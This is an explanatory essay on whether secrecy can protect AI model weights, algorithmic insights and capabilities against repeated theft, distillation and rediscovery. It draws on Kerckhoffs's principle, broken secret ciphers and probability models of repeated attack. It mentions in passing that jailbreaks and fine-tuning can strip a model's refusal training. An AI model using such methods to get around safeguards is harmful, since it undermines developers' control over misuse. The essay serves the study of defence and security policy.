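# Can secrecy keep AI capabilities and model weights secure against repeated attack?

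## What is being kept secret, and what would count as durable security?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. If a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and change the model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic instead keep the weights of their most capable models private and sell access over the internet, which protects their investment and lets them watch for misuse. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about whether the weights can stay private. The attackers include state intelligence services, which can keep trying for years despite repeated failures.

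AI systems today are built on neural networks, which pass information through layers of connected units. Each weight is a number that represents the strength of one connection. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training sets the weights. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts them slightly, and this repeats through billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a very long list of numbers, and a developer that lost it would have to train the model again.

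The list of weights takes up little storage space. Its size is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one needs. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion weights, which Our World in Data converts to roughly 700 gigabytes, or four bytes per weight. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, according to its *Kimi K3* page. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download as 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. The newer model has sixteen times as many weights as GPT-3 but takes up little more than twice the space, because its file uses only about half a byte per weight.

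A thief who copies such a file avoids the cost of training the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $490 million, based on some 246 million hours of work by Nvidia's H100 chips at a rental price of about two dollars an hour. The estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI, so the number of hours could be well off. Even if it were off by a factor of ten, training would still cost vastly more than copying the file, because the cost of copying doesn't depend on how much the owner spent on training.

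The thief still needs computers to run the model, and a large model needs powerful ones, but companies rent these out. When Willison wrote about the release of Kimi K3, seven providers were already selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price.

Closed and open-weight models differ in use mainly in where the computing happens. A closed model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can log requests, refuse them, ban users, or repair a fault for everybody at once. An open-weight model runs on machines that the user chooses. A hospital can keep its records in the building, and a small company can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on its own examples) for legal drafting or a minority language. Fine-tuning can also remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and the developer cannot see it happen. Some models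 fall between the two, such as closed models that customers can fine-tune through the developer's service. Open-weight models can also carry restrictions that open-source ones would not. Moonshot's licence, for example, requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement before they use the model.

### Weights, insights and capability

A closed developer keeps algorithmic insights secret as well as model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these insights as novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include a better way to clean training data, a new network design, and a trick for running a finished model more cheaply. As such improvements accumulated between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell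 by half about every eight months, so a developer that kept up with the techniques could get nearly three times as much out of the same chips after a year.

A thief can run stolen weights at once. Using a stolen insight takes chips, data and engineers, but a thief that has them can apply the insight to every model it builds from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve the model. Someone who had stolen the method before its publication would have gained no new model, but could have made all their later models more useful. An actor without the means to train models could do little with the same secret except sell it.

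Insights are also harder to contain than weights. Weights can sit on a few guarded servers, while an insight exists in code, documents, chat messages and the heads of everyone who works with it. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues pointed out that even the attention mechanism, which is central to most current models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The researchers saw no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The two secrets are also not fully separate, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

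Developers also try to protect the capability itself, meaning what the model can do, such as find flaws in software or plan a laboratory experiment. This is an unusual secret, because a company that sells access to a model advertises what it can do. The company keeps control over who uses the capability and for what, and this control matters most for safety. If a rival trains a different network by a different method and it can find software flaws equally well, the danger is the same, even if the two models have no weights in common. A developer can therefore keep its weights perfectly secure and still lose control over who uses the capability.

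### Theft, copying and rediscovery

The most familiar route is theft, in which an intruder or employee copies the weights out of the developer's systems (security specialists call this exfiltration) or takes the know-how. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This offers only limited reassurance, because spies and embarrassed victims have little reason to disclose a theft.

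Copying a model's abilities through its outputs requires no break-in. In a technique known as distillation, a customer asks a closed model many questions and trains another model on the answers. This helps followers catch up by transferring some of the closed model's ability, even though the weights never leave the developer's servers. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from leading ones. They add that distillation cannot by itself surpass the best model available, because it needs an existing model to learn from.

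Rediscovery means that somebody else works out the secret independently. How hard this is depends on how much of the original cost went into finding out what works, which seems to be most of it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and other research. A follower who already knows which ideas succeeded can skip much of this. Some of that knowledge comes from published papers and rumours, some from studying how the leading models behave, and some from product launches, which show that a capability is possible.

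How much followers save is less certain. If they skip the exploring, a larger share of their money should go to final training runs. Denain and Wu found that this share was 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 9.6% at OpenAI, which fits that prediction. But it was 12.3% at Z.ai, another Chinese company, which is only slightly higher than OpenAI's share. They call the evidence inconclusive, which is reasonable given that it covers only three companies.

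Locks, guards and background checks protect against theft. They do little against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers the developer's model gives to users, and nothing to stop a rival from reaching the same capability through its own research. A developer may therefore keep its weights secure and still not be the only one with the capability.

### Why a loss is final

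Once copies of a model's weights are circulating, nobody can recall them. Hosting sites can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users, but anyone determined will find a copy that someone else saved. Both sides of the debate over openness accept this. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a 2026 open letter in favour of published weights, says that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that developers cannot withdraw them.

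A stolen copy of a model cannot be recalled, and neither can a distilled model or a rediscovered method. The victim can tighten security around its next model, but it cannot patch the thief's copy or cut off the thief's access.

This means a developer can publish a closed model later but can't withdraw one it has already published. It also means that a company that stops 999 attempts to steal its weights and fails on the thousandth has only delayed the theft. Much of the disagreement is about whether that delay is worth having.

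### Zuckerberg's argument and the reply

The best-known case against relying on secrecy is a manifesto that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published in July 2024 when the company released the largest of its Llama models with open weights. TIME reported it together with critics' responses. Zuckerberg argued that China is good at espionage, and that most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop it from stealing the weights of advanced models. Closing models would therefore keep them from start-ups, universities and small businesses, but not from America's main rival. He wrote that the likely result was a world in which a few big companies "plus our geopolitical adversaries" have the leading models, and America is less likely to lead at all. He expected governments and large institutions to hold criminals in check, as long as everyone had models of a similar generation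 and the institutions had more computing power.

Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, answered that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can easily steal the technology, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free." Releasing the weights gives them at once to every state and criminal group that can rent the hardware, whereas a theft takes time and effort, may fail, and supplies only one thief, who may not share them. Zuckerberg's conclusion follows only if China is so likely to steal the weights, and so soon, that the delay gained wouldn't make up for what everybody else loses from secrecy.

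Miotti also said that in the face of catastrophic dangers, attackers need luck only once while "defense needs to get lucky every time." He was speaking of misuse, and gave the example of a virus that can kill within days while a treatment can take years to deploy. The same reasoning applies to a company guarding its weights, since a thief needs to succeed only once. His remark therefore counts against releasing dangerous models, but it also helps Zuckerberg's case by giving a reason to doubt that a closed model will stay closed.

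Zuckerberg's position had shifted by July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, given the risks of more advanced systems (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). The wider dispute revived in July 2026, when talk of a possible US ban on Chinese models led Meta, Microsoft and others to sign the open letter, which Amodei then answered (Fortune, 2026).

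### A test for durability

In the exchange that TIME reported, neither man said how likely a theft was, or how soon. Without that the argument cannot be settled, because "closed models are secure" and "closed models will leak" may both be true, of different attackers and different stretches of time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues go part of the way towards something testable. They ask what it would take to secure a given insight against an adversary of a given capability. Add a period and a probability, and a claim of durable security looks like this:

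> The secret S stays out of the hands of attacker A for a period T, with a probability of at least p.

Changing any one of the letters can change whether a secret counts as secure. For example, over two years a company might have a 95% chance of keeping its weights from a criminal gang but a 20% chance of keeping them from a major intelligence service (the figures are invented). Two people could disagree about whether that company is secure and both be right, if they have different attackers in mind. The research organisation RAND therefore grades the protection of weights by the attackers it can withstand.

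The acceptable chance of losing a secret depends on how much harm the loss would do. A firm protecting a commercial lead might accept an even chance of keeping it. If the weights could help someone start a pandemic, a one-in-twenty chance of loss may be far too high.

The hardest part to define is how long a secret must last. One answer is that it need last only as long as it makes a difference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an insight's shelf life, which ends when better techniques replace it or somebody else finds it. For whole models, the shelf life may be short. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, the owner of today's best model will lose most of its exclusivity in about a year even without theft, and keeping the weights secret for ten years will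 achieve little more than keeping them secret for one. Once others match the model, guarding this particular copy no longer matters much, although the model can still do harm.

Keeping a secret permanently and keeping it long enough are therefore different goals, and evidence against the first need not count against the second. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) takes a similar position on efforts to stop the spread of AI in general. It argues that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread but may not contain it permanently, and that in the long run more depends on controlling whatever turns models into harms. How long a secret must last depends on how long defenders need to prepare. A secret that leaks after two years has lasted long enough if defenders need six months to repair the software that a new model can break into, but not if they need several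 years to prepare for an engineered virus.

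## Are model weights like a cryptographic key?

Security engineers often repeat the slogan "no security through obscurity", which warns against protecting a system by hoping that attackers won't learn how it works. The slogan shortens an 1883 argument about military ciphers, whose author accepted that armies need secrets and asked which ones they can safely depend on. It therefore doesn't necessarily count against closed models, whose developers hide both the weights and the methods behind them.

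### Kerckhoffs's principle

When Auguste Kerckhoffs was a professor of German in Paris, the French army encrypted messages with a code dictionary, a book that replaces words and phrases with groups of numbers or letters. His *La cryptographie militaire* sets six requirements for a better system. It should work over the telegraph, one person should be able to carry and operate it, and it should not strain the user's mind. For security, he asked for a cipher that nobody can break in practice and a key that its users can remember without notes and change at will. He also asked that the system itself need no secrecy, so that it "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands", in the English translation that Gantmann and Akhawe reprint in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*.

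Kerckhoffs used "the system" to mean the tables, dictionaries and machines that people need to apply the cipher, as distinct from the key, which stays secret. He worried about how many people must hold these materials. Every commander who used the code dictionary needed a copy, so the army could lose one in any engagement, even if no officer was a traitor. The army would then have to compile and distribute a new book, whereas officers who lose a key only have to agree on another. He mentions that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help retake two towns.

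Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries thought he was asking too much. They argued that orders in battle matter for three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. Kerckhoffs answered that some messages matter for longer, such as a report from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. An enemy who has worked out the key from one message can also immediately read every later message that uses it. He wanted keys that people could change, but he doubted that commanders would change them on time during a long campaign, so he didn't want security to depend on it.

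The American mathematician Claude Shannon later gave the idea a mathematical form. Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, treats a cipher as a family of transformations, of which the key selects one:

> E = TᵢM

Here M is the message, Tᵢ is the transformation that key number i selects, and E is the encrypted text. Shannon assumes that the enemy knows the whole family of transformations and the probability of each key, but not i. If a cipher swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, the family has 26! members, or about 4 × 10²⁶. A system with only one transformation would have no secrecy, because anyone who knew the system could reverse the transformation.

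Shannon assumed that the enemy knows which cipher system is in use, though real codebreakers often don't. He argued that if the enemy is unsure which of three ciphers the sender used, the choice of cipher counts as part of the key and only triples the number of possibilities. He also called his assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because the users of any system must expect the enemy to find it out eventually.

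The computer scientist Steve Bellovin passed on a blunter version in a discussion on NANOG (2009), a mailing list for network engineers. Somebody from the US National Security Agency had told him that the agency designs its equipment on the assumption that the first unit produced goes straight to the Kremlin. Bellovin also said that encryption lets the sender protect a few keys instead of many kilometres of cable, which is easier. Another engineer, Stephen Sprunk, took the slogan about obscurity to be about systems so weak that an attacker who knows how they work doesn't need the key. He pointed out that it had never referred to keeping private keys secret.

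### Secret ciphers that failed

Several industries kept their ciphers secret anyway. Most of the specifications for GSM, the European standard for mobile phones, were published in 1990, but not its two ciphers, A5/1 and a deliberately weaker export version, A5/2. An outline of A5/1 leaked in 1994, but the full design of both stayed secret until 1999, when Marc Briceno worked it out from an ordinary phone. By then about 230 million customers relied on these ciphers, and cryptographers soon showed that a single PC could recover the key to an A5/1 conversation in real time.

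The Mifare Classic, a contactless card that went on sale in 1994, used a cipher with a 48-bit key, and the cipher's design stayed secret for about thirteen years. Around 200 million of the cards were in use in 2008, including London's Oyster travel cards. Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz had recovered part of the cipher by slicing up a chip and photographing it through a microscope. In *Dismantling MIFARE Classic*, Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues (2008) recovered the rest without opening a chip. They built a device for about €40 that impersonated a card, sent chosen inputs to a genuine card reader, and changed one bit at a time to see which bits affected the reply. Once they knew the cipher, they could work out a reader's secret key in less than a second from one or two attempts to log in.

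Changing the keys no longer helped, because an attacker could extract the new ones just as quickly. Transport companies could still look for cloned cards in their transaction records, and Garcia and colleagues stress that the damage depended on such safeguards. The manufacturer, NXP, asked a Dutch court to stop publication, but the judge refused, according to Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008).

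TETRA, a radio standard that police forces, armies and power companies use in many countries, lasted longer. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) developed it in the 1990s and showed its ciphers only to manufacturers and others who signed a confidentiality agreement. More than two decades later, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, described extracting three of the four ciphers from the software of a Motorola radio. One of these, TEA1, officially had an 80-bit key, but a hidden step cut it to 32 bits. That leaves about 4 billion possible keys instead of 10²⁴, so a laptop can find the right one in under a minute.

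In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, defended the secrecy to the journalist Kim Zetter. He said that export rules had required the weaker key, that governments had strongly recommended secrecy, and that ETSI knew of no attacks. Zetter replied that an intelligence agency would be unlikely to announce an attack. Murgatroyd made a stronger point when he said that, apart from the weakness in TEA1, the flaws were in the public part of the standard and had nothing to do with the ciphers.

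Meijer and colleagues agree that researchers could have found one of the worst flaws without seeing any of the secret ciphers. They suspect, plausibly, that the secrecy put people off looking. But the flaw sat for years in a document anyone could read, so publishing a design does not guarantee that somebody competent will study it. Bellovin makes a similar point about WEP, the first encryption standard for Wi-Fi, which he calls a glaring failure even though it was an open standard. Still, ETSI changed its mind within months. In November 2023 it promised to publish all of TETRA's radio ciphers, including three new ones, because outside scrutiny can find flaws before a system is in wide use (ETSI, 2023).

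These cases probably make secrecy look worse than it is. A secret cipher becomes famous when somebody breaks it, and governments still keep many military ciphers secret, so outsiders can't count how many have stayed secure. The cases can also make secrecy seem to last longer than it did, because a design may leak before researchers publish it. Meijer and colleagues think it likely that hostile states already had the specification of TEA1. TETRA's ciphers may have stayed secret from the public for more than twenty years, but from a major intelligence service for far fewer.

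In all three cases, the secret was inside millions of devices that an attacker could buy and take apart. Meijer and colleagues conclude that this kind of secrecy eventually collapses, though that need not be fatal if the system's security doesn't rely on secrecy.

### How weights differ from a key

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage compares model weights to cryptographic keys because many people benefit from them but few need direct access, even among the developer's own researchers. Weights and keys are very different in most other ways.

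| Property | Cryptographic key | Weights of a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 16 bytes for a common type | 1.56 terabytes for Kimi K3 |
| Cost of a replacement | A fraction of a second of computing | Months of training, at up to hundreds of millions of dollars |
| After a leak | The owner changes the key and the stolen one stops being useful for new messages | The stolen copy goes on working |
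| Machines that hold it in use | Often a single guarded device | Many chips for each running copy, and many copies |
| What a thief gains | The power to read or forge whatever the key protects | The model itself |
| Can a rival produce an equivalent? | Only by guessing | Yes, by training another model |

Model weights are harder to steal than a key because they are much larger. A dishonest employee can photograph a key or write it on a scrap of paper, but Kimi K3's weights are about a hundred billion times larger. Brundage suggests limiting how fast data can leave the building. Copying a file of that size would take about 21 minutes at ten gigabits per second, but 18 days at one megabyte per second, which would give the owner much longer to notice.

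Algorithmic insights lack the protection that weights get from their size. They look more like the code dictionary that Kerckhoffs criticized, because many people have to know them and the owner can't replace them after a leak. His argument therefore applies more strongly to insights than to weights. Brundage also expects that protecting a large share of these insights would cost too much.

The most important difference is that the owner can change a key after losing it. If an officer suspects that the enemy has the key, a new one protects later messages, although the enemy can still read any old messages it has recorded. Training a new model after a theft doesn't stop the thief from using the stolen one. Weights therefore don't meet Kerckhoffs's requirement that users be able to change the key. Gantmann and Akhawe remark that people who quote him often forget this requirement.

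Model weights are more like the message that a key protects. A developer can encrypt the stored weights with a key of a few dozen bytes and change that key at any time. This is Bellovin's trade again, with a large file in place of a long cable. But if the weights leak in readable form, changing the key won't help, just as it wouldn't for a message that has already been read.

Stolen weights are also more useful to a thief than a stolen key, because the thief needs only computers to run the model and can do so in private for years. To use a stolen key, the thief still needs intercepted messages to read or a victim to deceive, and forged signatures can reveal the theft.

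Secret keys are also less vulnerable than secret weights to a rival's independent work. A 128-bit key is one of about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, so if its owner chose it at random, skill won't help a competitor find the same one. Models are more like cryptographic methods, some of which researchers have discovered twice. If a rival trains an equally capable model, keeping the weights secret becomes much less valuable, whereas a key keeps its value for as long as it protects something.

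### Root keys and constant use

Model weights are in use all the time, which is an obvious objection to comparing them with well-guarded secrets. Brundage considers this objection first for nuclear weapons, which their owners have mostly kept from thieves. A sceptic can say that a weapon in a bunker is easy to protect. Brundage answers that planners must also be able to launch the weapons at any moment, and that states have spent billions of dollars on combining readiness with security. But a weapon on standby is still not in use, while a model may be answering thousands of people at once.

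Brundage's better example is the root signing key. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a chain of digital signatures to confirm that the site is genuine. The chain ends at the root key of a certificate authority, an organisation whose signatures browser makers have agreed to trust. Anyone who stole such a key could pass off fake websites as real. Brundage says that these keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, and that their owners routinely keep them safe even though billions of people depend on them.

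This answers the objection only in part, because people depend on root keys much more often than anyone uses them. An authority typically keeps its root key offline in a vault and takes it out only rarely, to sign a few intermediate keys that it uses for daily work. If an intermediate key leaks, the authority can cancel it and sign another without exposing the root key. Nothing can substitute for a model's weights in this way. The model uses them to calculate every word of every answer, so they have to be in the memory of working chips for as long as the service runs.

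A closer comparison is the hardware security module, a sealed device in which banks and large websites keep some of their busiest keys. It can sign or decrypt thousands of times a second without ever releasing the key, which shows that a key can be in constant use without being exposed. But the module protects a few bytes in one box, while a single running copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 would fill about twenty Nvidia H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. A popular service runs many copies, often in several data centres. Each machine has its own administrators, suppliers and software, any of which can give an attacker a way in.

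Brundage hopes to close the gap with confidential computing, hardware features that keep data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip. He says the versions available when he wrote could not handle weights of production size and had not been tested enough against serious attackers, so his comparison is best read as a goal for engineers. He writes that he has seen no argument that the goal is impossible. That is fair, but the security of root keys is weak evidence that anyone has reached it.

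### Three claims in one slogan

People who apply the slogan to AI can mean at least three things: that developers should publish the design of their defences, that they should publish the weights, or that they cannot make a model safe by hiding its flaws. Kerckhoffs's principle supports the first and third claims but has no bearing on whether to publish the weights.

Kerckhoffs wanted more openness about the design of defences than most companies would accept. He wanted military schools to teach the army's cipher openly, and he didn't mind if neighbouring countries copied it. Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's 1883 article online, reads it more cautiously. In his reading, designers must assume that the enemy will know the method, but they need not publish it. Either way, a developer can ask whether its weights would still be safe from an attacker who had the complete plans of the data centre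 and lacked only the keys and passwords. If not, the defence depends on knowledge that every departing engineer takes with them. The developer may still keep the plans private as an extra obstacle. But if developers shared such plans, smaller companies would not have to invent their own. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to pay for open, well-documented designs that let staff use a model without being able to copy it.

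A developer can be open about its defences and still keep its model weights secret, just as an army can publish how its cipher works and still keep its orders secret. The case for open weights therefore has to rest on other grounds, such as the benefits to users or Zuckerberg's belief that China will steal the weights anyway.

Kerckhoffs's reasoning does support a more modest criticism of closed models. If security should rest on secrets that the owner can replace, then nobody should rely for long on the secrecy of weights, which the owner can't replace. A government that worries about a dangerous model should prepare for a leak. The developer still has a reason not to release the model, though. Kerckhoffs could let the enemy have his cipher because it was useless without the key, but a model's weights are useful to anyone who can run them.

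In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, Bellovin and Bush (2002) argue that hiding a software flaw makes it less likely to be repaired and more likely to be exploited. Kerckhoffs took much the same view of ciphers. He published methods for breaking ciphers that French experts recommended for use in war, saying that foreign enemies might otherwise be the ones to profit from the weaknesses. The equivalent for AI would be a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. If a developer learns of a jailbreak and keeps it secret without fixing it, someone else can still find it.

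How much disclosure helps depends on whether anyone can fix the flaw and whether disclosure teaches defenders more than attackers. The law professor Peter Swire has built a model of the second question. Meijer and colleagues began warning the organisations concerned more than a year before they published. ETSI amended the standard in October 2022, but Murgatroyd admitted the following year that radios already in service did not yet have the fixes. A closed developer can fix its model much faster because users don't have to install anything. But outside researchers can search for flaws much more thoroughly in downloaded weights than in a model they can only query.

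## How does repeated attack wear down a secret?

Swire, who had worked on computer security in the Clinton White House, began *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) with two maxims that contradict each other. The military maxim "loose lips sink ships" implies that disclosing a defence weakens it, while the cryptographers' maxim "there is no security through obscurity" implies that disclosure strengthens it. In a reply to critics, *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), he said the article asked how far Kerckhoffs's principle applies outside cryptography.

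Part of Swire's answer concerns whether attackers or defenders learn more from a disclosure. A disclosure can alert attackers to a weakness they would have missed, and it can show defenders how to fix one. In an army, it usually helps attackers more, because commanders can inform their own troops in private and order them to improve the defence. The maker of a popular program can't warn millions of users without also warning hackers, and it can't order anyone to install a repair, so openness helps the defence more. Swire also describes cases where both effects are large, as when companies exchange warnings about attacks, and cases where both are small because the information is already public.

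The rest of his answer concerns repetition. An army that storms a walled city loses lives and money, while a hacker can probe a computer system thousands of times from a desk. In an earlier draft of the article, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire cited a US military figure of more than 10,000 attacks a month on military computers.

### Traps that work once

Swire's usual example is a pit covered with leaves, with a sharpened stake at the bottom. The first trespasser may well fall in. A trespasser who jumps clear will avoid the pit next time and can tell friends where it is.

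He then applies the trap to software. Suppose there are twelve ways to tamper with a program. The designer sets traps on eleven of them that freeze the program for good, and leaves the twelfth free for later repairs. A hacker who has only one copy and needs it to keep working has an 11 in 12 chance of ruining it on the first try. A hacker who can get more copies and remembers which ways failed needs at most twelve tries, and six and a half on average. Twelve hackers who divide the ways among themselves need only one try each.

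Suppose instead that the designer moved the traps at random after every attempt. Nothing the hacker had learned would help, and each try would have the same 1 in 12 chance of success. Even so, the hacker would get in within twelve tries about 65% of the time. Moving the traps nearly doubles the average number of tries, from six and a half to twelve, but a hacker who can keep trying still gets in eventually. The designer would also have to limit the number of tries or make failure do the hacker serious harm, as a fall into a real pit would. Here, the hacker loses only a copy of a program with each failure.

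How well secrecy works depends on how likely the hidden defence is to stop a first attack, how many attacks follow, how much attackers learn from each one, how widely they share what they learn, and whether the defender can change the defence between attacks. Secrecy protects best when what Swire calls "uniqueness" is high, meaning that each new attack closely resembles a first one.

In *Security & Obscurity* (2004), Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity objected to the software example because a hacker can run a program as often as necessary and would never need a second copy. Swire replied that some programs run on another person's system, where the hacker doesn't have continuous access. Aitel's description fits open-weight models, which anyone can attack in private, and Swire's fits closed models, where every attempt passes through the developer's service.

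Swire makes an exception for surveillance. A trespasser discovers a pit by falling into it, but can walk past a hidden camera and learn nothing unless the owner publishes the picture. Spies try to preserve this advantage. When British intelligence deciphered a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance during the First World War, it made the leak appear to come from the Mexican government so that Germany would keep using the same codes. An AI developer could publish the design of its locks, as Kerckhoffs would advise, and still keep the locations of its alarms secret.

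### What attackers gain from a failed attempt

Swire wrote about hidden facts about a defence, whereas model weights are what the defence protects. His factors still affect how long the protection lasts, and they imply different durations for weights, insights and capabilities.

A thief must get past several barriers in an unfamiliar network to reach the weights, so a first attempt will probably fail. It may still reveal which software the company uses or which employees have access. The company can make some of this knowledge useless by changing passwords, repairing software and moving people to other duties. Attempts over the internet are easy to repeat, but a spy who tries to recruit an employee risks exposure each time. The company can keep changing its defences until somebody takes the weights.

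Algorithmic insights are more vulnerable on almost every factor. An attempt to learn one may be a job interview or a chat at a conference, so a failed attempt has few consequences and the owner may never hear of it. A rival can also combine partial leaks. It can learn half of a method from a former employee and work out the rest, while half of a weights file is worth far less than the whole. The owner also can't change an insight once it has leaked.

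When the secret is a capability, rivals attack it by running their own experiments. They learn something from every failed training run, and everyone else learns some of it from published research. The owner can stay ahead only by building something better. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical study of when to release open-weight models, therefore treats the value of withholding a model as depending partly on whether adversaries can find a substitute by themselves.

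Attackers share less than Swire's model might suggest. Security experts told him that knowledge of new attacks often spread surprisingly slowly, because many hackers followed written instructions and gave up when a step failed. Disclosure does speed the spread. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that attacks on fully disclosed software flaws spread faster and reached more of the possible targets than attacks on flaws with only limited disclosure. For a developer worried about two or three intelligence services, sharing matters less, since each has the skill to succeed alone and little reason to help the others.

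### The arithmetic of many attempts

Suppose the owner of a secret has the same chance p of losing it in every period, and what happens in one period doesn't affect the next. The secret survives one period with probability 1 − p, and n periods with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of losing it at some point within n periods is therefore:

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians call p the hazard rate, the chance that the owner of an intact secret will lose it in the next period. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, the chance of keeping a secret for ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The half-life of such secrets is about 13.5 years, so the owners of a large group of them can expect to lose half in that time.

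| Chance of loss each year | Lost within 2 years | Lost within 10 years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 69 years |
| 2% | 4% | 18% | 34 years |
| 5% | 10% | 40% | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | 65% | 6.6 years |
| 20% | 36% | 89% | 3.1 years |

Additional attackers have the same effect as additional years. If five attackers each have an independent 5% chance of stealing a secret in a given year, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95⁵, or 77%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 23% in a single year and 92% over ten years. A secret that has held for years against one intelligence service may not last long once four others also try to steal it.

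One proposal in online discussion of AI security would call weights "state-proof" if a top-priority effort by a state such as China would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing to steal them within two years. This definition specifies an attacker, a period and a probability, so it meets the test for claims about durable security. But by the same calculation, if the risk stays constant, the chance of keeping the weights secure for ten years, or five such periods, is between 0.8⁵ and 0.9⁵, which is 33% to 59%. Weights that meet the definition could easily be stolen within a decade, although two years may be long enough if the model is obsolete by then.

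An owner can also start from an acceptable total risk and work out the yearly risk it allows. To have a 95% chance of keeping a secret for two years, the owner must hold the yearly risk of losing it to about 2.5%. To have the same chance over ten years, the owner must hold the yearly risk to about 0.5%.

A developer that replaces its best model every year is as likely to have its best model stolen at some point in a decade as one that keeps the same model throughout. At a 5% yearly risk, each model has a 95% chance of lasting its year, but the chance that somebody steals at least one of the ten while it is the newest is again 40%. Frequent replacement shortens the time for which a stolen model is valuable, which helps to protect a commercial lead, but it doesn't help much if a single theft could lead to a catastrophe.

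### Learning, repair and shared weaknesses

In practice the yearly risk changes, so the chance that the secret survives is the product of the yearly chances of survival, (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) and so on. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance of success in the first year and learn enough to add two percentage points every year, reaching 20% in the tenth. The risk of losing the secret over the decade is then 69%, compared with 18% if the attackers had learned nothing.

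Repairs can have an equally large effect in the other direction. If the annual risk of a leak starts at 5% and the owner halves it every year, the total risk never reaches 10%, however long the attacks continue. An eventual leak is mathematically certain only if the annual risk stays above some minimum or falls too slowly. But halving the risk every year would be very hard against an adversary that is also improving.

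Nobody can measure these changes well. In *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), the computer security writer Adam Shostack praised Swire's article but pointed out that it ranks factors as high or low without giving numbers. He thought it was particularly hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attack, and that defenders who guess too low make bad decisions. Swire agreed that this was often hard to estimate.

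The attempts may also be less independent than the formula requires. If five attackers all rely on the same software flaw, they succeed or fail together, and the yearly risk is 5% instead of 23%. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology makes this point about existing large-scale attacks, such as computer worms. Thousands of copies of a worm all try the same thing, so a target that withstands one typically withstands the rest.

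Uncertainty about a defence has a similar effect. Suppose half of all secrets have no chance of leaking and the other half have a 10% chance every year, but nobody knows which are which. The average risk in the first year is 5%, but only 33% of the secrets leak within ten years, because the weak ones leak first. By then, the average risk for the remaining secrets has fallen to about 2.6% a year. A long record of survival is therefore some evidence that a defence is strong, as long as the attackers and their methods haven't changed much.

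Lohn then considers independent attempts against a defence with several layers. If each of n layers fails with probability q, an attempt gets through all of them with probability qⁿ. In one of his examples each layer fails 43% of the time, and an attempt gets past ten such layers only about once in 4,600. Five attempts then have about a one in a thousand chance of causing a breach. Because each added layer cuts an attempt's chance of success by the same factor, seventeen more layers are enough to offset a millionfold increase in the number of attempts.

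This favours the defender only if the layers fail independently. An administrator who can pass every check, or a flaw in software that several layers share, may let an attacker past all of them at once. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds this way, adding layers can't reduce the risk per attempt below that, and 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn. Once an attacker has broken a layer, it stays open to that attacker, but every attempt gives the defender a chance to notice, throw the attacker out and repair everything. His example has 15 layers that take about 20 attempts each to break, a 5% chance of detection at every attempt, and 100,000 attackers. Each attacker needs nearly 300 attempts and has to go unnoticed throughout, so the chance that even one of the 100,000 succeeds is below 5%. Doubling the layers cuts that chance to about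 one in a hundred million.

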